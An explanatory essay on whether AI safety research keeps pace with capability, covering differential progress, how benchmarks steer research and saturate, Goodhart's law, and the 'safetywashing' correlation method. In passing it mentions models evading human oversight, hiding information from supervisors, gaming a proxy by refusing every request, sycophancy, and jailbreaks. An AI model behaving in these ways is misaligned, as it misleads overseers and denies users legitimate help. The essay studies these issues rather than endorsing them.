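# How research priorities and evaluation practice shape whether AI safety keeps pace with capability

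## What it means for safety to keep pace with capability

AI safety is the field of research and practice that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm through deliberate misuse or malfunction. A larger effort aims to make the same systems more capable. Researchers, governments and AI companies often ask whether safety is keeping pace with capability, and they give conflicting answers. They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the conflict arises because people use the phrase for at least three different comparisons.

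### Basic terms

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose models, which can write text, answer questions, produce code and, increasingly, operate a computer on a user's behalf. To train such a model, a developer starts with a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections as the network processes enormous amounts of text and other data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset, which adapts the model to a task or makes it more useful in general. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. The reward may be based on the preferences of human raters or on an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

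An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a model's performance, abilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after release. A benchmark is a standardised evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. A model that can write working malware but declines almost every request for it has the capability but a low propensity to use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines alignment as the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A safety property is any feature of a model that lowers the chance or the size of harm, such as resisting misuse or not deceiving users. Many safety properties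 are propensities, but some also depend heavily on capability. For example, a model has to recognise a disguised request for a weapon before it can refuse it.

### Effort, rate and adequacy

People who ask whether safety keeps pace with capability may be asking about effort, rate or adequacy. Effort is the share of researchers, money and computing power that goes to safety. Rate is whether safety properties improve as fast as capabilities do. Adequacy is whether a developer's safety is enough for the risk that its current models create. A hypothetical developer, scored from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, shows how much the answers can differ.

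| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research staff | 10% | 20% |
| Capability | 50 | 60 |
| Safety level achieved | 50 | 65 |
| Safety level needed | 50 | 80 |

This developer has doubled the share of its staff working on safety, and its safety score rose by 15 points while capability rose by only 10. But the safety score it needs rose by 30, so it has gone from exactly safe enough to 15 points short. Conversely, a developer could halve its safety staff and remain safe enough if a fix that took little work happened to succeed.

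The level needed would rise so fast partly because a system given more tasks fails more times at the same failure rate. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing catastrophic risks from AI, count reliability in "nines". An event with success probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so a system that works 99.9% of the time has three. Suppose such a system handles 10,000 tasks a day and fails about 10 times. A year later, its developer has cut the failure rate tenfold, to reach four nines, but customers now give it a million tasks a day, so it fails about 100 times. Keeping failures at 10 a day would have taken five nines.

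The failures may also get worse or harder to foresee. Hendrycks and Mazeika break risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and a more capable model can raise the hazard because a malicious user can do more with it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI says that smarter machines end up working in settings increasingly unlike the ones they trained in, where the values they learned may not carry over and their developers find it harder to predict what they will do.

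How much safety is enough depends on a judgement about harm as well as on measurement. For most products, engineers can name a level of reliability past which they accept the remaining risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such level exists for an existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, because a single failure would be irreversible. In their view, each extra nine of reliability is still worth having because it cuts the probability of catastrophe by a factor of ten. Two people could therefore agree on every score in the table except the one in the last row.

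Distinguishing the three meanings makes published verdicts easier to interpret. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current techniques for managing AI risk are "improving but insufficient". This is consistent because "improving" refers to rate and "insufficient" to adequacy. They add that their contributors disagree about how adequate current safeguards will prove, and that capabilities have improved faster than many experts anticipated.

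The *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), says more bluntly that responsible AI is "not keeping pace with AI capability". Responsible AI is a broader category that includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. The report's chapter *Responsible AI* (2026) offers two main pieces of evidence. First, almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few report consistently on responsible-AI benchmarks. Second, the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up about 55% from 233 in 2024.

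Neither figure measures adequacy directly. Publication habits show what companies choose to disclose, which is closer to a measure of effort. The incident count is related to harm, but it also grows when more people use AI and when more people report what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more. Harm per use may have gone up or down. The same Stanford chapter also reports that, in recent studies, training aimed at one dimension of responsible AI consistently degraded others, which is a reason to distrust any single safety score, including the invented one above.

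### Differential progress

If capability and safety both rise, it matters which rises first and by how much. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a policy of "differential technological development" for technology in general. Under this policy, people would try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up helpful ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous.

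Bostrom's argument starts from the weakness of bans. A feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably get built somewhere, because there are many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a machine that copies itself in the natural environment, a single breach could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and possibly in what order. With nanotechnology, defences should therefore be in place before many powers have the means of attack. With biotechnology, governments should speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons as long as they can. A development that helps attackers and defenders equally is roughly neutral for security.

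Sorting technologies this way is harder than the examples suggest. Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting, because it could shorten the dangerous period before nanotechnology defences were ready. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, replies that this holds only if superintelligence helps defenders more than attackers, and he suspects that few people today would classify work on superintelligence as risk reduction. He also thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans. Public opposition never stopped nuclear power, but it plausibly made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop, much as if they had been banned.

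Nielsen also gives less exotic examples. A missile shield is meant for defense, but a country safe from retaliation may be readier to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments power over individuals. A vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Nielsen found that well-informed people often deny that such cases are ambiguous, yet classify them in opposite ways with equal confidence. He still keeps the concept, because the answer is often clear for existing technologies, such as aircraft safety engineering, and he wants independent people to keep re-examining how new ones are classified.

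Hendrycks and Mazeika brought the idea into machine learning and narrowed it to the effect of one research method on one model, which a researcher can test. Suppose models B and C both score higher than model A on a safety measure, but only C is also more intelligent in general. Even if C scores as well as B, Hendrycks and Mazeika regard its effect on overall safety as unclear, because intelligence helps a model avoid mistakes but also makes it more dangerous in the wrong hands or with the wrong goals. They call the extra intelligence a "capabilities externality"; capability spillover is a plainer name.

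Their standard is that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved by default. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, use the term differential safety progress for technical improvements that disproportionately benefit a model's safety properties. The invented developer can illustrate it. Suppose that, across ordinary models, each point of capability brings half a point of safety with it. The developer's 10 points of capability would then have brought 5 points of safety anyway:

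differential gain = 15 − (0.5 × 10) = 10 points.

That is differential progress, but the developer is still 15 points short of the level needed. Differential progress is about how fast safety improves relative to capability, so it doesn't settle whether safety is adequate.

To show that such progress is possible, Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against their performance at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate classifiers tended to detect anomalies better, but some methods improved detection without substantially raising accuracy. With another method, which worked by raising capability, the model detected anomalies no better than its accuracy would predict. The demonstration covers one safety property in one kind of model, and Ren and colleagues fairly describe the empirical part as narrow.

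Someone who expects large safety gains by default will find all of this less urgent. If capability brought enough safety with it, the level of safety achieved would keep up with the level needed, and its source wouldn't matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that capability will do this because, as philosophers have long held, intellectual virtues are distinct from moral ones, and an agent can be knowledgeable, quick and rigorous without being honest or kind.

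### Can anyone separate the two?

Many people who build AI think the distinction between safety and capability is misconceived. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that it is a "false dichotomy" to talk about the two separately, and that his company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Anthropic, another developer, wrote the same year that it exists in large part because safety research has to be done on "frontier" systems, the most advanced of their time. Both statements appear in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* states the idea most sympathetically, suggesting that building AI and aligning it might go together like building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing. But it adds that many people in the field think the best hope is to delay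 superintelligent AI until somebody knows how to align it, and to them advancing AI looks like the opposite of the plan.

Safety researchers may well need capable models to work on, though companies that sell such models have an interest in saying so. That need would not make safety results inseparable from capability results, because a researcher can study a powerful model and still measure what the study added to its safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika also question how often the need arises. They argue that many important safety problems can be studied with existing models, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and then use the results.

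The other claim is that a single change to a model often improves both safety and capability, which makes it much harder to track the two separately. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves give examples. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Reinforcement learning from human preferences is meant to make a model behave as people want, and because people want clever assistants, it can also make the model more capable. Truthfulness includes accuracy, which is a capability, along with honesty and calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Commercial incentives add to the overlap, since a model that confidently makes things up is hard to sell. Some developers deliberately look for overlap. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists among its principles a search for safety methods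 that become more effective as models become more capable.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) sees the overlap as a reason for alarm. He argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes human control, and concludes that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

The overlap prevents a clean division of research into safety and capability, but it does not rule out the more modest distinction needed to judge pace, between safety that would have come with greater capability anyway and safety that required separate work. That distinction has to rest on measurement, because labels are a poor guide. Ren and colleagues set out plausible arguments for and against counting alignment with human preferences as safety research, and judge such arguments too fragile to show whether progress on it differs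 from progress in capability. They propose defining AI safety as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general gains in capability.

A useful separation of safety from capability also has to account for the harm that spillover can do. If a method adds 12 points of safety but makes the model so much more capable that the required level of safety rises by 20 points, its users are worse off than before, even though the safety score has improved. A method that had little effect on capability in one generation of models may also have a large one in the next, so Nielsen's advice to re-examine missile shields regularly applies just as much to research methods.

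### From measurement to decision

Whether safety keeps pace, in any of the three senses, depends on a sequence of choices. Researchers first choose some properties of models to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and draw large communities to them, so what researchers measure affects which problems others work on. Companies, governments and foundations then pay the salaries and computing costs for part of that work. They do so in a market where, as Bengio and colleagues note, a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. When a model is nearly ready, its developer runs evaluations, whose results do not reliably predict how the model will behave in use. The developer's managers use those results, under the same commercial pressure, to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it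 back, and a safety property that nobody measured at the start is unlikely to influence their decision.

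## How benchmarks direct research effort

In the 1980s, researchers at IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to judge work on speech recognition and machine translation by a shared test. As Raji, Bender and colleagues recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the test consisted of public training data, competitors, and a referee who scored their entries. Researchers who had been getting new results about twice a year could now check an idea every hour. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and money with making this arrangement the norm in AI, and with helping to move the field from symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, to machine learning.

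### The benchmark cycle

A modern benchmark begins when a team publishes a dataset and a metric, usually with a public leaderboard. Practical concerns can determine what goes into it. GLUE, an influential test of English comprehension, started from 30 proposals that its team collected by informally asking colleagues. The team cut these to eight or nine tasks, mainly based on licences, data formats and whether models still had room to improve.

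Other teams then compete for the top score. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), a study of how researchers share datasets, explains why benchmarks appeal to them. A laboratory that cannot afford to collect data can still take part, and everyone can agree on who is ahead without waiting for peer review or a theory of why the method works.

Winning scores appear in papers and later in product announcements. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in January 2021, the company called this an "important milestone toward general AI". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) counts 166 benchmarks that at least two of five leading laboratories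 report. A team that improves one of these scores can expect customers and rivals to notice.

Effort then moves to whatever raises the score. According to Raji and colleagues, this happened with chess in the 1960s. Programs won games by searching deep into possible sequences of moves, so search came to dominate AI research while researchers neglected other problems and methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports a similar argument by Koch and Peterson, who say deep learning displaced several older methods around 2014 partly because benchmarks favoured methods that improve reliably with scale. If a researcher needs a record score to publish in a prestigious venue, improving a proven method is also the safest choice.

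Eventually the leading models all score about the same on a benchmark, so it no longer separates them. This is called saturation, and when it happens, somebody publishes a harder benchmark. For example, Fashion-MNIST replaced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after researchers decided the digits were overused and too easy.

### Evidence that benchmarks steer research

The best-known studies of this process describe research from before ChatGPT. In a position paper that focuses on ImageNet (a huge collection of labelled photographs) and GLUE (a set of language tasks), Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can represent "vision" or "language understanding" in general, and that researchers who assume otherwise end up pursuing an arbitrary collection of tasks. They support this with historical examples but don't measure how often it happens.

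Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, used the datasets available for each task. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, close to the figure for income in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's data. After controlling for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though less in language processing than elsewhere. Across the whole field, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

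Researchers concentrate on the same datasets even when they have alternatives. In most tasks, they had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks, yet they used the borrowed ones more. Only 7.49% of image generation papers tested their models on datasets made for that task. So a group that publishes a benchmark for a neglected problem can't count on others using it.

Researchers also emphasise performance when they describe the value of their work. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the qualities they presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers. Only 15% gave any justification for connecting the work to a need in society, one paper discussed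 possible harm, and one more mentioned it. The readers reached only moderate agreement on which values each paper contained, but that disagreement is too small to explain the gap between 96 papers that raised performance and two that raised harm.

None of these studies shows that benchmarks cause researchers to change direction. Researchers may gather around a dataset because they already care about the problem. Birhane and colleagues read only famous papers, so they cannot tell whether stressing performance helped make those papers famous. Koch and colleagues suggest that benchmarks let elite institutions shape the research agenda, but say they have not tested this. Some researchers think the effect is enormous. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), believes that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken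 many more years to accept deep learning, though this cannot be tested.

Newer work has broadened the criticism without establishing whether benchmarks cause research effort to shift. *Position* (2026) argues that the field judges work by benchmark numbers even though the winner often depends on which test set somebody happened to choose. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the study of stated values to other parts of computer science, but leaves to future work whether those values correlate with citations or funding. A proper test of cause would compare problems that received a benchmark with similar problems that did not, before and after the benchmark's release. DARPA's programme comes closest, but DARPA supplied grants along with the benchmark, and the money alone might have drawn researchers to the problem.

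Benchmarks seem very likely to steer research to some degree, since publication and publicity depend so much on them. It is unknown how large this effect is compared with that of money or scientific fashion.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Akhtar and colleagues have measured the last stage of the cycle. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they take the gap between the best model's score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best model's score, *s*₅. They divide it by the standard error of the gap, SE, which estimates how much the gap would vary by chance, and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

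*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

If the best model scores 92%, the fifth-best scores 90%, and the standard error is 4 points, then *R* is 0.5 and *S* is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 80% instead, *S* would be close to zero. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed it more often.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to treat a test of *n* questions as though it had only √*n*, which they did to keep very large benchmarks from distorting the comparison. The test in the example would have 10,000 questions but count as having 100. With the full 10,000, the standard error would shrink to 0.4 points, and the same 2-point gap would give an index of practically zero. When they used the full count on their own data, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation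 of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The finding that benchmarks saturate with age is therefore firmer than the finding that nearly half are saturated. Their data also suggest that keeping the test questions private does little to delay saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of tests for AI agents, reports that the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. Recent benchmarks have lasted even less time.

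FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. As QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. GPT-6 Astra was scored on a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch published in June 2026 in an update addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to score on, the best model of July 2025 would have solved less than 9% of the rest.

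SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real software problems and runs automatic tests on the code it writes. Leading systems solved about 20% of the problems in mid-2024, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore fail 82 or more of the 500, while a model that had memorized the expected answers might pass, so a higher score near the top of the leaderboard no longer clearly indicated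 better coding ability.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran short of hard enough tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 214 minutes. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A correction in March had lowered some recent values by up to 20%, a small change compared with this rise. Extending the suite is slow because timing three experts on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of skilled labour. By the time METR finished, those tasks might also be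 too easy.

### Graded tasks as training signals

Programs can grade tasks like those in FrontierMath and SWE-bench, so developers can use such tasks to train models as well as to compare them. This adds a very direct step to the benchmark cycle.

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. The average score is 0.25. Each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below, so the training algorithm makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. This is repeated over many tasks. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks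 that the model solves only some of the time.

Before training on graded tasks became common, a benchmark improved models mainly by prompting researchers who saw a low score to think of a better method and try it. With graded tasks, a developer who has enough tasks, a reliable grader and enough computing power can raise performance without anyone having a new idea about the problem. Training on the benchmark's own questions would ruin it as a test, so a careful developer writes or generates similar ones. Models should improve especially fast at mathematics and coding under these conditions, and their scores show that they have. But developers also made other changes to their models in the same months, so it is unclear from the scores alone how much of the gain came from graded tasks.

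### Properties without a cheap grader

The method works just as well for a safety property that a program can grade, but many safety properties are hard to grade, partly because of the cost. Grading a million attempts costs almost nothing if a program only has to compare two numbers. If an expert paid $60 an hour has to spend ten minutes on each attempt, the grading costs $10 million and takes about 167,000 hours.

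Rare failures make safety evaluation more expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. One success on a famous problem is news in capability research, but a safety team learns very little from one success about how often the model will fail.

Some properties are hard to benchmark because nobody has the right answer to grade against. A grader can check whether a proof is valid, but to check whether a model would hide information from its supervisors, researchers first have to build a situation in which the model could hide something and they would know. Some capabilities are also hard to grade, such as judging whether a research idea is worth a year's work, and models may improve slowly at those too. However, this difficulty affects a large share of safety research.

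The available public tests are consistent with this. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities most closely connected with losing control of an AI system. The count leaves out tests that developers or governments keep private, so these capabilities may still be tested, though private tests can't start a public competition.

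### Goodhart's law

When a direct grader costs too much, developers use a proxy, which is easier to measure and usually correlates with the property they want. They might train a second model to imitate expert judgements, or count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people target it.

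Part of the problem is statistical and arises even when nobody tries to influence the score. Suppose a model's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width across models. A developer that picks the highest-scoring model, at 10 points above average, should expect only 5 of those points to reflect true quality, because choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors.

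The damage can be much greater when a developer trains a model directly on the proxy. A model rewarded only for refusing dangerous requests can earn a perfect score by refusing everything, including harmless questions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warned that relying on fixed metrics invites this sort of gaming. They found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates, and that only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Under a simple pass/fail rate, a developer gets as much credit for preventing an insult as for preventing usable instructions for a weapon. If insults are easier to prevent, the developer has a reason to work on those first, and perhaps only on those.

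A proxy can remain useful when a model is optimised against it. If a set of software tests covers everything the users need, a model can pass only by writing a good program, so training on those tests produces what the developer wants. A proxy becomes less reliable the less closely it matches the goal and the more strongly the model is optimised against it. Safety work often has to use proxies that match its goals poorly, so the cheap graders that would help it catch up with capability are also the least trustworthy.

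### Benchmarks built for safety

If benchmarks attract effort, safety researchers can build their own, and they have built many. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 250,000 papers on language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release, of which nearly 50,000 were about safety. They examined 31 safety benchmarks from that period, covering hallucination, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

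Of these benchmarks, 87% had publicly available code, compared with 44% of 382 other papers on the same topics. But only 39% of the benchmark repositories ran without repairs. Benchmarks whose code ran without repairs had a higher density of citations, which Chu and colleagues use as a stand-in for adoption, and so did benchmarks by prominent authors. Measures of code quality showed no such association. The set is small, and well-known researchers may choose more interesting problems. Still, the results suggest that a safety team that wants others to work on its problem should publish code that runs the first time.

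HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, shows how closely a safety benchmark can follow the pattern of capability benchmarks. Researchers had been testing their jailbreaks in different ways, so it was hard to tell which attacks were strongest or which defences worked. HarmBench gave them a common list of harmful requests and an automatic classifier to judge whether a model had complied. Mazeika's team used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and introduced a training method that made a model harder to jailbreak. Work on jailbreak resistance then had a shared dataset, an automatic grader and a way to raise the score, which were most of what had made progress on capability benchmarks so fast.

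It is harder to establish whether HarmBench drew in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. Jailbreaking was already a busy topic, and the benchmark's own creators produced the first defence. The sample that Chu and colleagues collected doesn't suggest a simple link between benchmarks and activity either. It has 12 benchmarks and 246 other papers on jailbreaks, but 13 benchmarks and only 103 other papers on hallucination. HarmBench clearly helped to organise the work, but there is much less reason to think that it created the interest. Some of the progress on safety benchmarks may also have come from general gains in capability, which raise many safety scores.

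Safety benchmarks also concentrate on problems researchers already understand. Yu and colleagues classify 170 of the 210 benchmarks they examine as tests for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 look for new versions of risks researchers already expect, and five cover known weaknesses of machine learning that safety work usually overlooks. Only two look for failures nobody had foreseen. In one of those two, Perez and colleagues had language models write the test questions, which let them search for unfamiliar behaviour with little effort and revealed failures they had not thought to ask about.

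## How to tell whether a safety score only tracks capability

A developer that trains a larger model and does no extra work on safety may still see its score on a safety benchmark rise. That rise isn't differential safety progress, but the score alone doesn't distinguish this developer from one that made a separate effort on safety. Ren and colleagues devised a way to find the benchmarks on which the two cases are easy to confuse, using only test scores for a few dozen models.

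### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates its concern for the environment, and Adam Scholl had already used it as the title of a LessWrong post in 2022. Some people reserve it for publicity with little real safety work behind it.

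Ren and colleagues suggest three ways that capability research comes to be presented as safety research. First, a paper passes for safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it, though it would have passed for ordinary capability research if others had written it. Second, a company under pressure from the public or regulators can improve its public image by reporting safety scores that rise with every larger model. Third, researchers describe capability work as safety work in grant applications because a funder wants to pay for safety. Ren and colleagues did not measure how common any of these is.

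### Calculating a capability score

The method first reduces each model's results on many capability benchmarks to one number, then checks how closely a safety benchmark follows that number.

1. Choose *m* models and *b* capability benchmarks, and put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a table *Z*. Without this step, a benchmark on which scores range from 10 to 90 would count for far more than one on which they range from 60 to 70.
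3. Find the set of weights *w*, one per benchmark and with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sums of the models' scores vary as much as possible. These weights are the first principal component.
4. Calculate each model's capability score, *cᵢ* = *w*₁*zᵢ*₁ + *w*₂*zᵢ*₂ + … + *w_b* *zᵢ_b*.
5. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale if necessary so that a higher score means a safer model.
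6. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores. This is the capability correlation.

A chart with two capability benchmarks as its axes and each model as a point illustrates the third step. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capability score is its position along that direction. With two standardised benchmarks that correlate positively, each benchmark always has a weight of about 0.71, so a model with standardised scores of 1.0 and 0.6 has a capability score of 0.71 × 1.0 + 0.71 × 0.6, or about 1.1. With twelve benchmarks, the cloud has twelve dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

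Ren and colleagues applied this to 26 open chat models (models fine-tuned for conversation) from eight developers. The models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, which are the adjustable strengths of a network's connections. The twelve capability benchmarks included MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical questions).

The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores, which follows almost directly from how strongly the benchmarks correlate. The average correlation between them was 0.675, and if every pair of the twelve had correlated by exactly that amount, the first component's share would have been (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have been closer to one-twelfth. The component is therefore good evidence only that a model that does well on one of these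 tests tends to do well on the rest.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the study on LessWrong, where a reader asked why they hadn't simply averaged the twelve scores. adamk replied that the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, and that he suspected an average would lead to very similar results. The data support him. The chat models' results on each of the twelve benchmarks correlate with the capability score by between 61.5% (MATH, a set of competition problems) and 89.7% (MedQA), so the weights can't differ enormously.

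The capability score ranks some models oddly. Among the Qwen-1.5 chat models, the 72-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 32-billion one, and both scored below a Llama-3 model with only 8 billion. Partly as a check, Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it. Where no published figure existed, they multiplied six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model trains on). For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. Among base models, which have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned for conversation, compute and capability score correlated at 96.5%.

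### Rank correlation

Spearman's correlation compares the order of the models on two measures and ignores the distances between them. If *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, and no models tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, five invented models could be ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on capability and on two safety benchmarks.

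| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 3 |

On test A, only models S and T have swapped places compared with the capability ranking. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On test B they add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Someone who knew only the capability ranking could predict the results of test A quite well, but not those of test B.

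Ren and colleagues judge whether a correlation is high by comparing it with two others. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%, and the average correlation among their own capability benchmarks is 67.5%. They consider a "safety" benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability hardly distinct from a capability benchmark. They count any correlation below 40% as low.

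With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in twenty, so when Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, the true correlation could be zero. The real uncertainty is larger because the models aren't independent, as eight of them are Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes. With fewer models, chance can produce convincing patterns. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two tests of AI agents across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

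### Results for the 2024 models

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The table shows some results for chat models, with ρ as a percentage.

| Benchmark | What a safe model does | Capability correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral situations correctly | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Picks the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
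| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Jailbreaks: GCG | Resists text strings optimised by an algorithm | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Jailbreaks: human-written | Resists prompts collected from the internet | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks: TAP | Resists prompts that another model writes and refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
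| MACHIAVELLI | Plays text adventures without doing harm | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |
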